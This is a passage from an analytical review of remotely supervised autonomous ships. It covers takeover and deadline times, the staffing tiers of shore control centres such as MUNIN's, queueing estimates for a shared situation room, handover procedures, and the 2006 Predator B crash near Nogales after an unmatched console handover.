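Braga and Fjørtoft try to turn the two times into conditions that a ship's software could check during a port call. They describe four states. S1 is normal operation. In S2, something has changed and the system requests help from the remote operation centre. In S3, the situation has worsened and the system requests that the centre take direct control. In S4, the ship enters a fallback state, normally because both times have run out or the centre cannot take control.

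They give example conditions for the first two states:

| Quantity | S1, normal operation | S2, warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | below 10 knots | below 8 knots |
| Visibility | above 3 nautical miles | above 2 nautical miles |
| Current | below 5 knots | below 4 knots |
| T_MR | below 20 seconds | below 15 seconds |
| T_DL | below 30 seconds | below 25 seconds |

The conditions for T_DL are reversed. They set an upper bound, which is right for T_MR, but safety requires a lower bound on T_DL. A ship whose automation could cope alone for an hour would fail the test for normal operation because its T_DL exceeds the 30-second limit, while a ship with a T_DL of 5 seconds and an operator who needs 19 seconds would pass.

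The wind limits are inconsistent as well. Elsewhere in the paper, Braga and Fjørtoft say that wind above 10 knots triggers the change to S2. But in their example, S2 requires wind below 8 knots, so a ship in a 12-knot wind would meet the conditions for neither state. On a calm, clear day, it could meet the conditions for both. Rødseth and colleagues require that conditions neither overlap nor leave gaps, and these limits do both. The limits for current have the same problem, while those for visibility go in the sensible direction.

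The intention is probably sound. In both states the figure for T_DL is 10 seconds longer than the one for T_MR, which looks like a safety margin. It also makes sense to require a faster response in S2, when the operator already knows something is wrong. The following version keeps both ideas. The wind limit of 15 knots and the current limit of 6 knots in S2 are invented for illustration.

| State | Physical conditions | Operator and deadline |
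|---|---|---|
| S1, normal operation | wind up to 10 knots, visibility at least 3 nautical miles, current up to 5 knots | T_MR at most 20 seconds, T_DL at least 30 seconds |
| S2, warning | wind up to 15 knots, visibility at least 2 nautical miles, current up to 6 knots | T_MR at most 15 seconds, T_DL at least 25 seconds |
| S3, direct control | anything else inside the operational envelope | the operator has control, or is taking it before T_DL runs out |
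| S4, fallback | anything else | nobody has taken control in time, or nobody can |

The ship is in the first state in the list whose conditions all hold, so it is always in exactly one state.

The printed limit of 8 knots could still serve as the condition for returning to normal. If the ship entered S2 when the wind rose above 10 knots and returned to S1 only when the wind fell below 8, a gusty wind around 10 knots would not keep triggering new alerts.

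The automation should start its fallback when the deadline passes, even if the operator needs more time. The description of S4 suggests waiting for both times to run out, which would also be a mistake. If an operator needs 40 seconds and the deadline is 30 seconds, the automation has to act after 30. Braga and Fjørtoft's definition of T_DL supports this, because T_DL ends when the automation must begin its fallback.

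### Measured takeover times

The 20 seconds that Braga and Fjørtoft allow for T_MR in normal operation may be too short. According to *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), early experiments on highly automated inland vessels by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) found that takeovers can be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Christensen and colleagues report no sample size or spread for this result. It is a reason to doubt a maximum of 20 seconds, but it doesn't establish what the maximum should be.

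In Rødseth and Wennersberg's opinion, an operator in a remote centre could very likely take over safely in less than a minute. They rely partly on a 2017 car experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, which they take to indicate that seven seconds may be enough for a driver to take over safely, though they acknowledge that a ship is different from a car.

Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, reprints in full an experiment in which 34 people each watched 24 animated videos of a three-lane road. The videos lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and showed either four or six other cars. After each one, participants placed the cars on an overhead view of the road and indicated how fast each was going relative to their own. They reproduced the layout more accurately after longer videos, up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving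 at 20 seconds. Nobody took control of a car, and participants were watching the road from the first frame, so the experiment did not directly test how long a driver who has to put down a phone needs to take over.

People therefore need at least about 7 seconds to remember where the other cars are, and they may need longer to make the right decision. In a second experiment in Lu's thesis, 32 people watched similar videos, some of which ended with a car slowing to a halt in front of them. They then chose whether to brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. After watching for 9 seconds, they chose correctly in only 75% of the hazardous situations.

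Other car studies measure how soon drivers touch the controls, and their figures tend to be shorter. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2025 systematic review, finds mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Because these are means, the slowest drivers must have taken longer than 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster in urgent situations, and other tasks, especially demanding ones, tend to slow them down. The review finds no consensus on a single takeover time for all situations.

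A driver can also react before understanding what is going on. Lu cites a simulator study in which drivers looked up after about half a second and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but took about 3 seconds to check the mirrors. In another, drivers needed at least 8 seconds of warning to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along. Further research suggests that drivers can take 20 to 40 seconds to regain fully stable control of the car. The longer figures are the relevant ones for T_MR, because its definition requires more than having hands on the wheel.

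A takeover time is also easy to confuse with a time budget, which is the time an experimenter gives the driver. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a driving simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which each request to take over came when the car was seven seconds from a collision. Those seven seconds are a deadline, so they correspond to T_DL. To find T_MR, a designer also needs measurements of how the drivers respond.

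Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few controlled experiments on remote ship operators, reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. Thirty-two participants, some navigators and some gamers, supervised either one or three simulated vessels and had either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Each participant intervened twice, once after an automated alert and once after having to notice the problem without one. They performed worse with 20 seconds than with 60, worse with three vessels than with one, and worse without a decision support system. Watching passively for 30 minutes instead of 5 affected their boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither group did better overall.

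The number of vessels matters when setting a T_MR, because an operator who is fast enough with one ship may be too slow with three. A time measured with one ship can't simply be applied to a larger fleet.

A person who is elsewhere on board needs minutes to respond. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about what happens when a junior officer calls them to the bridge. To the master, the ship has been running by itself until the call. The masters estimated that reaching the bridge and understanding the situation would take them an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine call. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

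For their most stressful calls, the masters recalled needing 3.1 minutes on average and having 8.1, but these averages could hide individual cases in which the master came too late. Nine of the 47 gave 5 minutes as their emergency response time, and Wróbel and colleagues point out that a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time. A master who needed the full 10 minutes would also fail the rule in the encounter above, where T_DL is exactly 10 minutes.

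These are memories and estimates from a small group of volunteers, and they include the walk to the bridge, which an operator in a control room doesn't have to make. Still, they suggest that 20 minutes is a cautious figure for an emergency. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 of 37 said the same of the bridge alarms. A remote operator alerted by the automation has no officer to ask and may need longer to understand what is wrong.

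Warning people earlier can shorten their final response. In a simulator study with 41 drivers, Lu tested a request to watch the road, issued 12 seconds before a pedestrian crossing. If pedestrians crossed, a request to take over followed 5 seconds before a potential collision. Drivers performed better and reported a lower workload with both requests than with the takeover request alone. The early request lets drivers do part of the work that T_MR covers before the deadline becomes tight. A warning state like S2 could do the same for a ship's operator.

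Automated cars that rely on remote staff often stop first so that the operator doesn't have to respond before a deadline. In the procedure that experts outline in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the car notifies the remote operator while bringing itself to a safe state, probably a standstill. The operator connects, assesses the situation and only then takes over. If the car has stopped somewhere safe, T_DL is practically unlimited, and an operator who takes two minutes causes a delay but no collision. If it has stopped on a railway crossing, T_DL is still limited. Switching from automation to a remote operator without such a stop is still unexplored, according to the same study.

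### Unknown deadlines and slow operators

The rule compares a minimum and a maximum that nobody can establish with certainty. This is the main objection to relying on it.

Automation calculates its deadline from what it has detected and what it predicts. In the earlier example of the fishing boat, the radar had not detected the net, so nothing triggered an alert. Predictions can also be wrong, since, as Rødseth and colleagues concede, it is generally impossible to know what a person steering another ship will do in a complex situation. Christensen and colleagues add hazards that software can recognize only if it knows what an object means. A flag showing that divers are in the water is a small object with plenty of room around it, so a program that uses only geometry may plan a course right past it.

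Human response times are a problem because they have no clear maximum. Most operators will respond within a minute, but occasionally one will be in the toilet, dealing with another ship, or ill. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 responses take less than a minute and that a control centre receives ten calls a day. About once every hundred days, a response will take a minute or longer. Better tests can measure how often this happens, but they can't eliminate slow responses.

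Ships usually need a safe fallback for when the operator is late. In the design by Rødseth and colleagues, the automation keeps control while it waits for the operator, and if T_DL expires, it enters a fallback state, such as stopping and holding position. T_MR can then be a time that operators meet in nearly all cases rather than a true maximum, and the rare late response leads to an unnecessary stop.

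This works only if the fallback begins early enough. In the encounter between two ships, the automation reserved 5 minutes for the manoeuvre. If its fallback is to stop and that takes 8 minutes, it has to begin 8 minutes before the ships meet, and T_DL shrinks from 10 minutes to 7. Even then, stopping may not remove the danger if the other ship keeps approaching.

As a precaution against uncertainty about T_DL, the automation can calculate its deadline as if the other ship were about to make the most awkward turn it is capable of. If the result is too short or the calculation is unreliable, the ship is no longer in constrained autonomous mode and an operator has to be at the controls. Dense traffic would then mostly be outside the constrained autonomy domain, as it is in the Norwegian example.

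Pessimistic assumptions about the vessels on the radar do not help when the automation fails to recognise a hazard. Christensen and colleagues are working on this problem. In their design, a fast program monitors the camera image for anything unusual and alerts the operator. A slower model that can interpret images then chooses a short, cautious manoeuvre from a set of options, or holds position, until the operator takes over. The manoeuvre is meant to gain time, which in effect lengthens T_DL.

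The choice of manoeuvre was tested on 40 harbour scenes, and the whole sequence was run once on the water. Models that answered in under 10 seconds retained most of the slower models' understanding of the scenes. In scenes with a fire, the system kept a greater distance than methods based on geometry alone. The system is an early prototype that uses only cameras, and the evidence that its program can detect unusual scenes comes from a small test.

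The reply is therefore much stronger for late operators than for unrecognised hazards. A fallback can make up for an operator who takes too long to respond to an alert, but automation that doesn't recognise a hazard triggers neither an alert nor a fallback. Where such hazards are common, as in a channel with fishing nets, operator assisted mode is safer, because a person watches the ship continuously and has the authority to change its course.

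## How control rooms are arranged in tiers

Control rooms arrange their staff in tiers so that a front-line operator who is not allowed to steer can reach someone who is. The most complete published design is still MUNIN's. It exists only on paper and in simulators, though later researchers have built on it.

### The MUNIN shore control centre

Rødseth assumes one operator for every six ships. Five operators, who have 30 ships between them, share a supervisor, an engineer, a captain, and a relief operator with a workstation for six ships. They also share a situation room from which a team can steer one ship directly. A centre serves 100 ships.

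Rødseth labels these figures as assumptions. They are slightly inconsistent, since 100 ships make three groups of 30 with ten left over. The ratio of six also understates the centre's staffing. Each group has nine people on duty for 30 ships, or about three ships per person. If it takes five employees to fill one post day and night, each group needs 45 employees.

The table's numbers come from Rødseth, and its descriptions of each role come from MacKinnon and colleagues, *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) and MUNIN's *Research in Maritime Autonomous Systems*.

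| Role | On duty per 30 ships | Commands | What the role passes upward | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 5 | monitoring, changes to the voyage plan and operational envelope, course and speed from the desk | problems the operator cannot solve, to the supervisor | "immediately" for a red flag, no figure |
| Relief operator | 1 | presumably the same as an operator | not stated | not stated |
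| Supervisor | 1 | none described; allocates work among the staff | requests for help, to the captain or engineer | not stated |
| Engineer | 1 | none described; advises and manages maintenance | recommendations, to the captain | not stated |
| Captain | 1 | final decisions, direct control from the situation room | nothing, as head of the group | not stated |

No role has a deadline in minutes. The "immediately" that goes with a red flag applies only to the operator, not to the supervisor or captain. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) says that whether an operator should have six seconds or six minutes to take over depends on how complex the situation is and how closely the operator has been following it.

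MUNIN's design lets even the lowest tier, the operator, update the ship's operational envelope, which affects every later encounter on the voyage. It would be safer to let the operator tighten the limits at any time but require the captain's approval to loosen them.

The desk and the situation room also overlap in the control they give an operator. According to Man and colleagues, an operator can change a ship's course and speed from the desk. The situation room adds a joystick, a projected sea chart and software that predicts how the ship will move. It is therefore suited to precise manoeuvring, and an operator who only needs to steer away from another ship may be able to stay at the desk.

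### The path of an alarm

Suppose one of the 30 ships is a bulk carrier on the open ocean, travelling at 16 knots, the service speed of MUNIN's example ship. Another ship should give way but does not, as in one of the project's test scenarios. The ships are closing at 32 knots, and a red flag appears on the operator's screen when they are 4 nautical miles apart, seven and a half minutes before they would meet.

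The operator silences the alarm, opens the ship's dashboard and looks at the chart and radar. If the operator can't solve the problem from the desk, they ask the supervisor for help, and the supervisor calls the captain. The captain and the operator go to the situation room, where the captain takes the joystick and the operator explains what has happened. The relief operator would presumably take over the other five ships, though Rødseth does not describe that person's duties.

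MUNIN attached no times to these steps, so the following ones are invented.

| Step | Completed after (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|
| Operator notices the flag and opens the dashboard | 0:30 |
| Operator understands the situation and asks for help | 1:30 |
| Supervisor reaches the captain | 2:00 |
| Captain and operator arrive in the situation room | 3:30 |
| Captain understands the situation and takes control | 4:30 |

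The captain has three minutes left. If the ship needs five minutes for its avoiding manoeuvre, as in the earlier encounter between two ships, the captain is two minutes too late. For this chain of people to act in time, the alarm would have to sound when the ships are just over 5 nautical miles apart.

MUNIN tested a hypothesis that, at about 4 nautical miles, an operator has time to understand the situation before suddenly having to take direct control and make evasive manoeuvres. MacKinnon and colleagues did not reject it, but it concerns a single operator, and each further person in the chain uses up some of the same seven and a half minutes.

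A trial of the centre showed how the chain can become even slower. Over two days, four master mariners and a ship's engineer took turns as operator, captain and engineer, while a project member played the supervisor. In the collision scenario, the operator thought the problem was manageable without help and later admitted, "I called the captain late". The captain was supposed to make the final decision but initially knew nothing about the situation and had to catch up through conversation and shared displays. Man and colleagues conclude that the captain became the weakest link in the team's awareness.

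When an engine failed, the operator asked for help sooner, knowing the problem needed an engineer. This suggests a drawback of hiring experienced navigators for the front desk. The more confident they are that they can handle a navigational problem, the longer they may wait before passing it on. Five participants are too few to show how often this would happen, and some of the software was unfinished, but no rule told the operator when to ask for help.

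A centre could base such a rule on the two times from the previous section. The operator would have to ask for help while the response deadline, T_DL, is longer than the time needed to get the captain into control. In the example, T_DL is two and a half minutes when the alarm sounds, and the captain needs three minutes from the operator's request, so the operator would have to ask half a minute before the alarm. At 4 nautical miles there is therefore too little time to use the situation room, and the operator should turn the ship from the desk.

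The supervisor could instead call the captain as soon as any red flag appears. With the same invented times, the captain would be in control after three minutes instead of four and a half, which is still half a minute late. But the captain would then have to respond to many alarms that the operator could have handled alone.

Porathe proposes a screen that opens with the alarm and counts down to the moment when the automation will carry out its own plan, so that everyone involved can see the deadline. He intends it for decisions that operators have between one and ten minutes to make. He thinks the automation should take full responsibility for split-second decisions.

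Alarms from the engine room go through more people. In MUNIN's scenario of a failed injection pump, the flag is yellow. The operator acknowledges it and involves the engineer, who analyses the fault and advises the captain. The captain decides what to do, and the operator does it. Involving so many people is reasonable for a fault that can wait an hour, but the same procedure would be far too slow to avoid a collision.

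### When the situation room is occupied

One situation room for 30 ships is enough only if they rarely need it at the same time. Suppose that each ship needs the room for half an hour every ten days. This doesn't have to be an emergency, because MUNIN's captain and operator also use the room when a crew is about to board a ship before it enters port. The 30 ships then make three requests a day. The load, which is the average number of ships that need the room at any moment, is

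a = 30 × 0.5 hours / 240 hours = 0.0625

If the requests come at random and independently of one another, a formula that Erlang developed for telephone lines gives the probability that a request finds the only room occupied:

B = a / (1 + a) = 0.0625 / 1.0625 ≈ 0.059

About 6% of requests, or roughly one every six days, find the room occupied. The formula assumes that these requests are dropped, but a ship in difficulty has to wait. If every use lasts exactly half an hour, ships that have to wait will wait 16 minutes on average. In the collision example, the ships would meet in less than half that time.

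The result depends heavily on the assumed half hour. Porathe thinks that a mature autonomous ship must be under automatic control 99% of the time. If operators handled all of the remaining 1% from the situation room, each ship would need the room for 2.4 hours every ten days. The load would rise to 0.3, and the room would already be occupied for 23% of requests. Operators would handle some of that 1% from their desks, so the true load should be lower, but a load of 0.0625 already assumes very capable ships.

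Sharing rooms between groups makes it much less likely that a request will arrive when no room is free. If three groups of 30 ships share their three rooms, the combined load is 0.1875, and only about one request in 1,100 arrives when all three are occupied. Giving a single group a second room would also reduce the share of requests that arrive when no room is free, from 6% to about 0.2%.

A room can't be used without a captain, however, and Rødseth's design has one captain per group. The captain also makes the final decision about engine faults. If these take another 20 minutes per ship every ten days, the captain will already be busy when about 9% of calls come in, even if there are plenty of rooms. To get the full benefit of sharing, captains would have to be able to take over ships from any group, including ships they don't normally deal with.

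Operators have the same problem on a smaller scale. If each of an operator's six ships raises one alarm a day and each alarm takes ten minutes to handle, about 4% of alarms will arrive while the operator is dealing with another. In a group with 30 ships and 30 alarms a day, this would happen to somebody slightly more than once a day, so overlapping alarms would be a routine part of the job.

These figures all assume that requests are independent, but a storm can cause several at once. Suppose that six of the 90 requests the 30 ships make in 30 days come at the same time because six ships have run into the same storm. The average load hasn't changed, but five of the six ships find the room occupied, and the last waits two and a half hours. With about five ordinary clashes, that makes about ten in the month, or 11% of all requests, and half of them happen on the same day. A centre can reschedule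 a port approach to avoid a clash, but it can't reschedule requests caused by a storm.

According to Porathe, a ship in MUNIN's design that loses contact with the centre should stop in a fail-to-safe mode. If the centre's own connection fails, all 30 ships could stop, and nobody in the situation room could help them. If the connection then returns and ten of the ships need the situation room's help before they can continue, the tenth would wait four and a half hours.

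Porathe would prefer a ship without contact to do whatever carries the least risk. It might continue for some time across an empty ocean, or leave a busy shipping lane before stopping. Such a ship may never need the situation room, so this approach would also shorten the queue.

During the failure itself, a second centre with a separate connection would help if it had staff to spare, but more rooms in the same building would not. MacKinnon and colleagues imagine a chain of centres around the globe that pass ships along so that the centre in control always has daylight. They suggest this to avoid night shifts, but it could also provide a backup.

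### How many ships one person can supervise

MUNIN's main hypothesis was that one operator could monitor and control six ships at the same time. Most of its trials did little to test this. In two sets of sessions in Warnemünde, Germany, in September 2014 and February 2015, the operator monitored six ships, but each scenario involved a single event on one ship and the other five caused no trouble.

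In May 2015, the project added a harder test at Chalmers University in Sweden. One or two of the ships raised several yellow flags, several red flags or both, while the operator also had administrative tasks such as radio calls. MacKinnon and colleagues recorded the timing of events, measured workload and gave participants a questionnaire about their awareness of the situation. Participants generally handled the parallel tasks well and prioritised them sensibly, but they had to concentrate hard.

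MacKinnon and colleagues tested whether one operator can cope with six ships and two simultaneous events. They call the result "inconclusive" because they had analysed only part of the data, but they provisionally keep the hypothesis. They describe no comparison with operators who had fewer ships, so even a clear success would not have shown how much harder it is to handle six ships than three.

The situation room had the poorest result of any part of the centre, and the lower tier depends on being able to pass difficult cases to it. MUNIN's engineers expected its manoeuvring software to let a team foresee the ship's track and handle the ship safely and precisely, but this was the only hypothesis that the final report rejected. MacKinnon and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to limited functions and to operators having had too little time to get used to how the ship handled. Some tests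 with experienced navigators succeeded.

In the best controlled comparison, by Veitch and colleagues, participants performed worse with three vessels than with one. According to the published dataset (Veitch, 2023), which can be used to measure performance and reaction time, the vessels were simulated autonomous ferries. The experiment varied five factors, including the number of vessels and the time available, and assigned the combinations at random. Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, which is also the number of participants. If each participant received a different combination, 16 supervised one ferry and 16 supervised three.

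This design separates the effect of extra vessels from the effect of having less time. It doesn't show whether two vessels would be too many, or how much worse six would be. Because participants had at most 60 seconds to deal with the critical event, the result is stronger evidence against giving one person several ferries in a harbour than six bulk carriers in mid-ocean, where there is usually more time.

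In *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), thirteen men, from maritime students to working mariners, each supervised one, three or six simulated ships at MARIN, a maritime research institute in the Netherlands. The screens were partly modelled on MUNIN's. Each man completed four half-hour sessions, three of which included an incident, such as a rudder failure or another ship breaking the collision rules.

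Participants with three or six ships felt less aware of the situation and reported a higher workload than those with one, but the three-ship and six-ship groups hardly differed. Reaction times averaged 37 seconds with one ship, 25 with three and 52 with six, but neither these differences nor those in how close the ships came to others were statistically significant. With only four or five people in each group, a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

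Some participants took control of the wrong ship because selecting a ship on one screen did not select it on all the others. This led to at least one grounding. At some point, every participant with more than one ship spent too long on one and left the others unwatched.

Twice, a participant with six ships took manual control of one to slow it down, turned to the others, and returned to find it aground. The system had no command for changing a ship's speed while the automation steered, so the participant had to take over the steering as well. Tactical control would probably have prevented both groundings, because the automation would have continued to steer. The number of ships one person can handle therefore depends partly on the commands available.

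Arholm asked the participants how many ships one operator could safely monitor and control. Their answers ranged from two to more than ten. The most common answer was four, but only three people gave it.

*Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (Man, Weber and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of another prototype with six people. The participants made decisions late and trusted the automation too much, even though the prototype was built on a complete ship's bridge system, so better equipment alone may not solve these problems.

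The support for six is weak, though none of these studies shows that it is impossible. Christensen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most existing centres give each operator one vessel. They knew of no published demonstration that one person can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

### Later designs and centres in service

MUNIN's figure of six ships per operator was only for the quiet open ocean. Porathe explains that an operator would have fewer ships in complex waters, and probably only one during mooring. Suppose that 24 of a group's 30 ships are on the open ocean, five are in busy waters and one is mooring. If an operator can handle two ships in busy waters, the group needs eight operators, with four for the ships on the open ocean, three for those in busy waters and one for the ship that is mooring. Rødseth's ratio provides five and a relief operator.

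Porathe's proposal, which is still only a concept, would mix these duties within a shift, so that an operator alternates between quiet ocean passages and demanding port entrances. Each duty would have its own readiness level, based on how much time the operator may need to respond. The automation could then alert an operator with six ships earlier than an operator with one.

Arholm describes another proposal, from MUNIN, in which the operator actively monitors each of the six ships for five minutes and then passively monitors all of them for 30. Each ship therefore gets five minutes of individual attention an hour instead of the ten mentioned earlier. Arholm points out that MUNIN did not explain how it had arrived at this schedule or tested it.

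The length of the passive period may also matter. In an experiment by Mackworth, which Arholm cites, people watched a clock for occasional skipped seconds, and their performance fell sharply after 30 minutes. Thirty minutes of passive monitoring had little effect in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, perhaps because an emergency is easier to notice than a skipped second.

Some staff don't need to watch the ships. MUNIN's captain and engineer are effectively on call, since they become involved only when the supervisor asks for them. A company could save money by letting them wait at home, but the journey would then count towards T_MR, the maximum response time. A 30-minute journey would be too long for a captain who is needed to prevent a collision, though acceptable for an engineer if the fault can wait until morning.

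A centre could also put navigation and machinery in separate rooms, so that each team has fewer screens and works within its own field. But some dangers are obvious only to somebody who knows about both. Porathe gives the example of the cruise ship Viking Sky off Norway in March 2019. Early in the morning, its four diesel generators raised 18 alarms about low lubricating oil, which each cleared within seconds. The ship continued towards an exposed stretch of coast in a severe gale. In the afternoon the generators shut down automatically to avoid damage, and the ship drifted without propulsion until it was about one ship's length from running aground.

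Porathe based his account partly on an interim investigation report, and the ship had its whole crew on board. But the same thing could happen in a centre with two rooms. The engineers would know about the oil alarms and the navigators about the weather, and perhaps neither team would see enough reason to turn back.

Public bodies have started to define the jobs in such centres more carefully, though so far only as designs on paper. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) has published a study of the roles and processes in future centres for a short-sea feeder ship, a bulk carrier and a ferry. EMSA's *Competence Tables* separate the work of a system administrator from that of a navigator, who serves as watch officer for ships at least 30 metres long. The navigator's job is more demanding than the operator's job in MUNIN's trial, where Man and colleagues compared the operator to a receptionist.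 The UK government's *RO Role Descriptor* (2025) sets out initial considerations for dividing remote operators into levels of responsibility.

On the road, the robotaxi company Waymo already has two tiers of remote staff. At sea, Massterly's centre in Horten, Norway, is one of the few control centres in service. Its Chief-to-Shore project, which Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping company Wilhelmsen launched in November 2024, has added ships in steps. In July 2025 Massterly received approval to operate one vessel from shore, and in October it received approval for two vessels per operator, according to Workboat365. It began a trial with three vessels in February 2026.

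On the first shift of that trial, a technician in the centre supervised the container ship Yara Birkeland and the vessels Marit and Therese, which cross the Oslo fjord for the company ASKO. All three had bridge crews on board, and the technician said that dialogue with the crew made the arrangement work. The project's name and its emphasis on engineering suggest that the job moving ashore is mainly the chief engineer's, which would put navigation and machinery even further apart than in a centre with two rooms.

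Supervising Massterly's three ships is therefore very different from supervising MUNIN's six. If something goes wrong with the navigation, a crew that already knows the situation can take the helm. The crews in effect do the job of the situation room, and no ship has to wait because each has its own crew. Massterly plans to develop simple "traffic light" displays and monitoring for a whole fleet. If the crews eventually leave, the company will have to provide people ashore who can take over, and those people may be busy with another ship. Workboat365 reports no reaction times or errors from the trial, so it is hard to judge how close the company is to operating without crews aboard.

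*Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations* (Aarset, 2026) describes another, more ambitious Norwegian project, which plans extensive automated operation on the Lavik–Oppedal ferry route from autumn 2026, with fully autonomous ferries that people monitor from shore. Aalberg and Alsos, researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, have asked whether operators will hesitate to take control if doing so leads to a penalty. Operators could also hesitate to call the captain if their company treats every call as a failure by the operator. In MUNIN's trial, the operator called the captain late even without such a penalty.

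## How control passes between automation, people and rooms

A captain who decides to take over a ship has to get control from the automation, an operator at a desk or a colleague in another control room. This transfer is risky because operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, according to Zhang and colleagues. Rødseth and Wennersberg regard transitions between operator and automation as a designed feature of the system, not as fallbacks, so designers have to plan them for ordinary operation as well as for emergencies.

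### The handover sequence

A complete handover has seven steps. In the example below, an operator on shore is steering a ship into a harbour, with the rudder 10 degrees to port and the engine at 40% thrust, and hands control of it to a colleague at another desk.

| Step | In the example | Likely result of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Request or alert | The first operator asks the second to take the ship | The second operator does not know that anyone needs them |
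| Identification of the receiver | Both check which desk is to control which ship | The second operator takes the wrong ship |
| Transfer of the situation picture | The first operator describes the traffic, the plan and anything the sensors have missed | The second operator steers towards a hazard the first knew about |
| Matching of control positions | The second operator sets the rudder to 10 degrees to port and the thrust to 40% | The ship turns or changes speed when control passes |
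| Acceptance | The second operator presses a button to take control | The first operator may let go with nobody ready |
| Confirmation | The ship reports to both desks that it now obeys the second | Each operator may think the other has control |
| Release | The first operator stops steering and turns to other work | Two people try to steer |

Control passes to the second operator between acceptance and confirmation. The first operator should keep watching until the ship has confirmed the change, because the second may say "I've got it" after pressing the wrong button. The second operator must match their controls to the first operator's just before accepting, and the first should hold the controls still until then. Otherwise the second operator may copy a rudder angle that has since changed.

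### One controller at a time

Rødseth and Wennersberg's rule that only one party is in control at any moment has to apply to each function separately. They point out that different control centres may control different processes on the same ship. One centre could therefore control the engine while another controls the helm, but two centres controlling the helm at the same time would break the rule.

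The simplest way to keep exactly one controller in charge of each function is for the ship to store that controller's name and reject commands from anyone else. When the receiver accepts a handover, the ship replaces the old name with the new one in a single step, so the function never has two controllers or none.

If no acceptance arrives, the party handing over remains the named controller. An operator keeps steering and looks for somebody else to take over. Automation keeps control until its response deadline, T_DL, and then starts its fallback, which it also controls.

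Suppose the automation offers control of a ship travelling at 10 knots, with a deadline of 60 seconds, and the operator accepts after 70. By then the ship has been braking for 10 seconds, so the briefing and the matched lever positions are out of date. The software should cancel the old offer at the deadline and make a new one that describes the ship's current state.

Waiting for the previous controller to release control works only if that controller can still act. If an operator collapses or a console freezes, the receiver must be able to take control without a release. A frozen console led to the best documented handover failure in remote operation.

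### The crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was patrolling the Mexican border at night. Its pilot worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, and sat in a ground station at Sierra Vista, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what happened in its *Brief of Accident* (2007).

The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the other, but either console could fly the aircraft. Each had a "condition lever" whose function depended on the console's role. On the flying console, the forward position let fuel into the engine and the middle position cut the fuel off. On the camera console, the middle position locked the camera's iris, and operators usually left the lever there. If that console took over the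 flying with its lever still in the middle, the engine would stop.

Shortly after the pilot began his second turn at the controls, at 3 a.m., the data on his console froze. He decided to switch to the camera console, and the agent got up and left the station. The checklist for the switch had five items:

1. Turn the stability system on.
2. Set the ignition to "hot".
3. Match the stop and feather control, which is the condition lever.
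4. Match the speed lever.
5. Match the power lever.

The pilot said he had verified the stability system and the ignition, but he did not use the checklist. He told investigators that he was in a "hurry" and had not matched the levers. Control passed at 3:32:57 with the condition lever in the middle position. Four seconds later the display showed an engine-out warning.

The NTSB believes the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. He saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that the camera console's main display did not normally show engine data, that the warnings on its other display were not ordered by priority, and that every fault had the same alarm tone. The technician in the station heard the alarm and thought it meant a satellite link had been lost. The pilot wrongly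 concluded that the second console had frozen too.

The crew shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would fly its automatic lost-link route. Without engine power, it sank below the line of sight of the station's radio. The pilot had telephoned his former instructor, who arrived from a hangar across the ramp, looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong positions. The aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

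Following the third item on the checklist would have prevented the crash. The checklist also called for pilots in both seats, ready to switch back. Under CBP's procedures, the technician should have acted as co-pilot. A second person reading out the list would probably have caught the error.

A technical check could also have caught it. After the accident, somebody proposed a design change to block the transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles disagreed. The NTSB had not received enough detail to judge it. A simple block also has a weakness, because the pilot was switching consoles after one had frozen, and software might no longer be able to read the frozen console's levers. A safer check would compare the new console's levers with the state of the aircraft, whose fuel valve was open, and show the pilot which lever to move. The autopilot was holding height, speed and heading before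 the switch, so the pilot probably had time to move it.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, whom CBP required to be in the station when this pilot flew. The contributing factors included repeated console freezes, and a log recorded 16 of them since December 2005. The pilot had 519 hours on an earlier model, the Predator A, whose console had no condition lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. The training events he had not completed included handover procedures on the ground and in the air, according to his records.

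The crash had causes beyond one man's hurry. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard drone had stopped after its crew switched operating positions and the fuel was cut off, though that crew managed to restart it. In 2006, the main protection against this was still a line on a checklist.

### Automation to operator

Either the operator or the system can start a handover to human control. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a backup operator, who watches the ship and decides whether to take over, from an operator on standby, who waits for a takeover request from the system.

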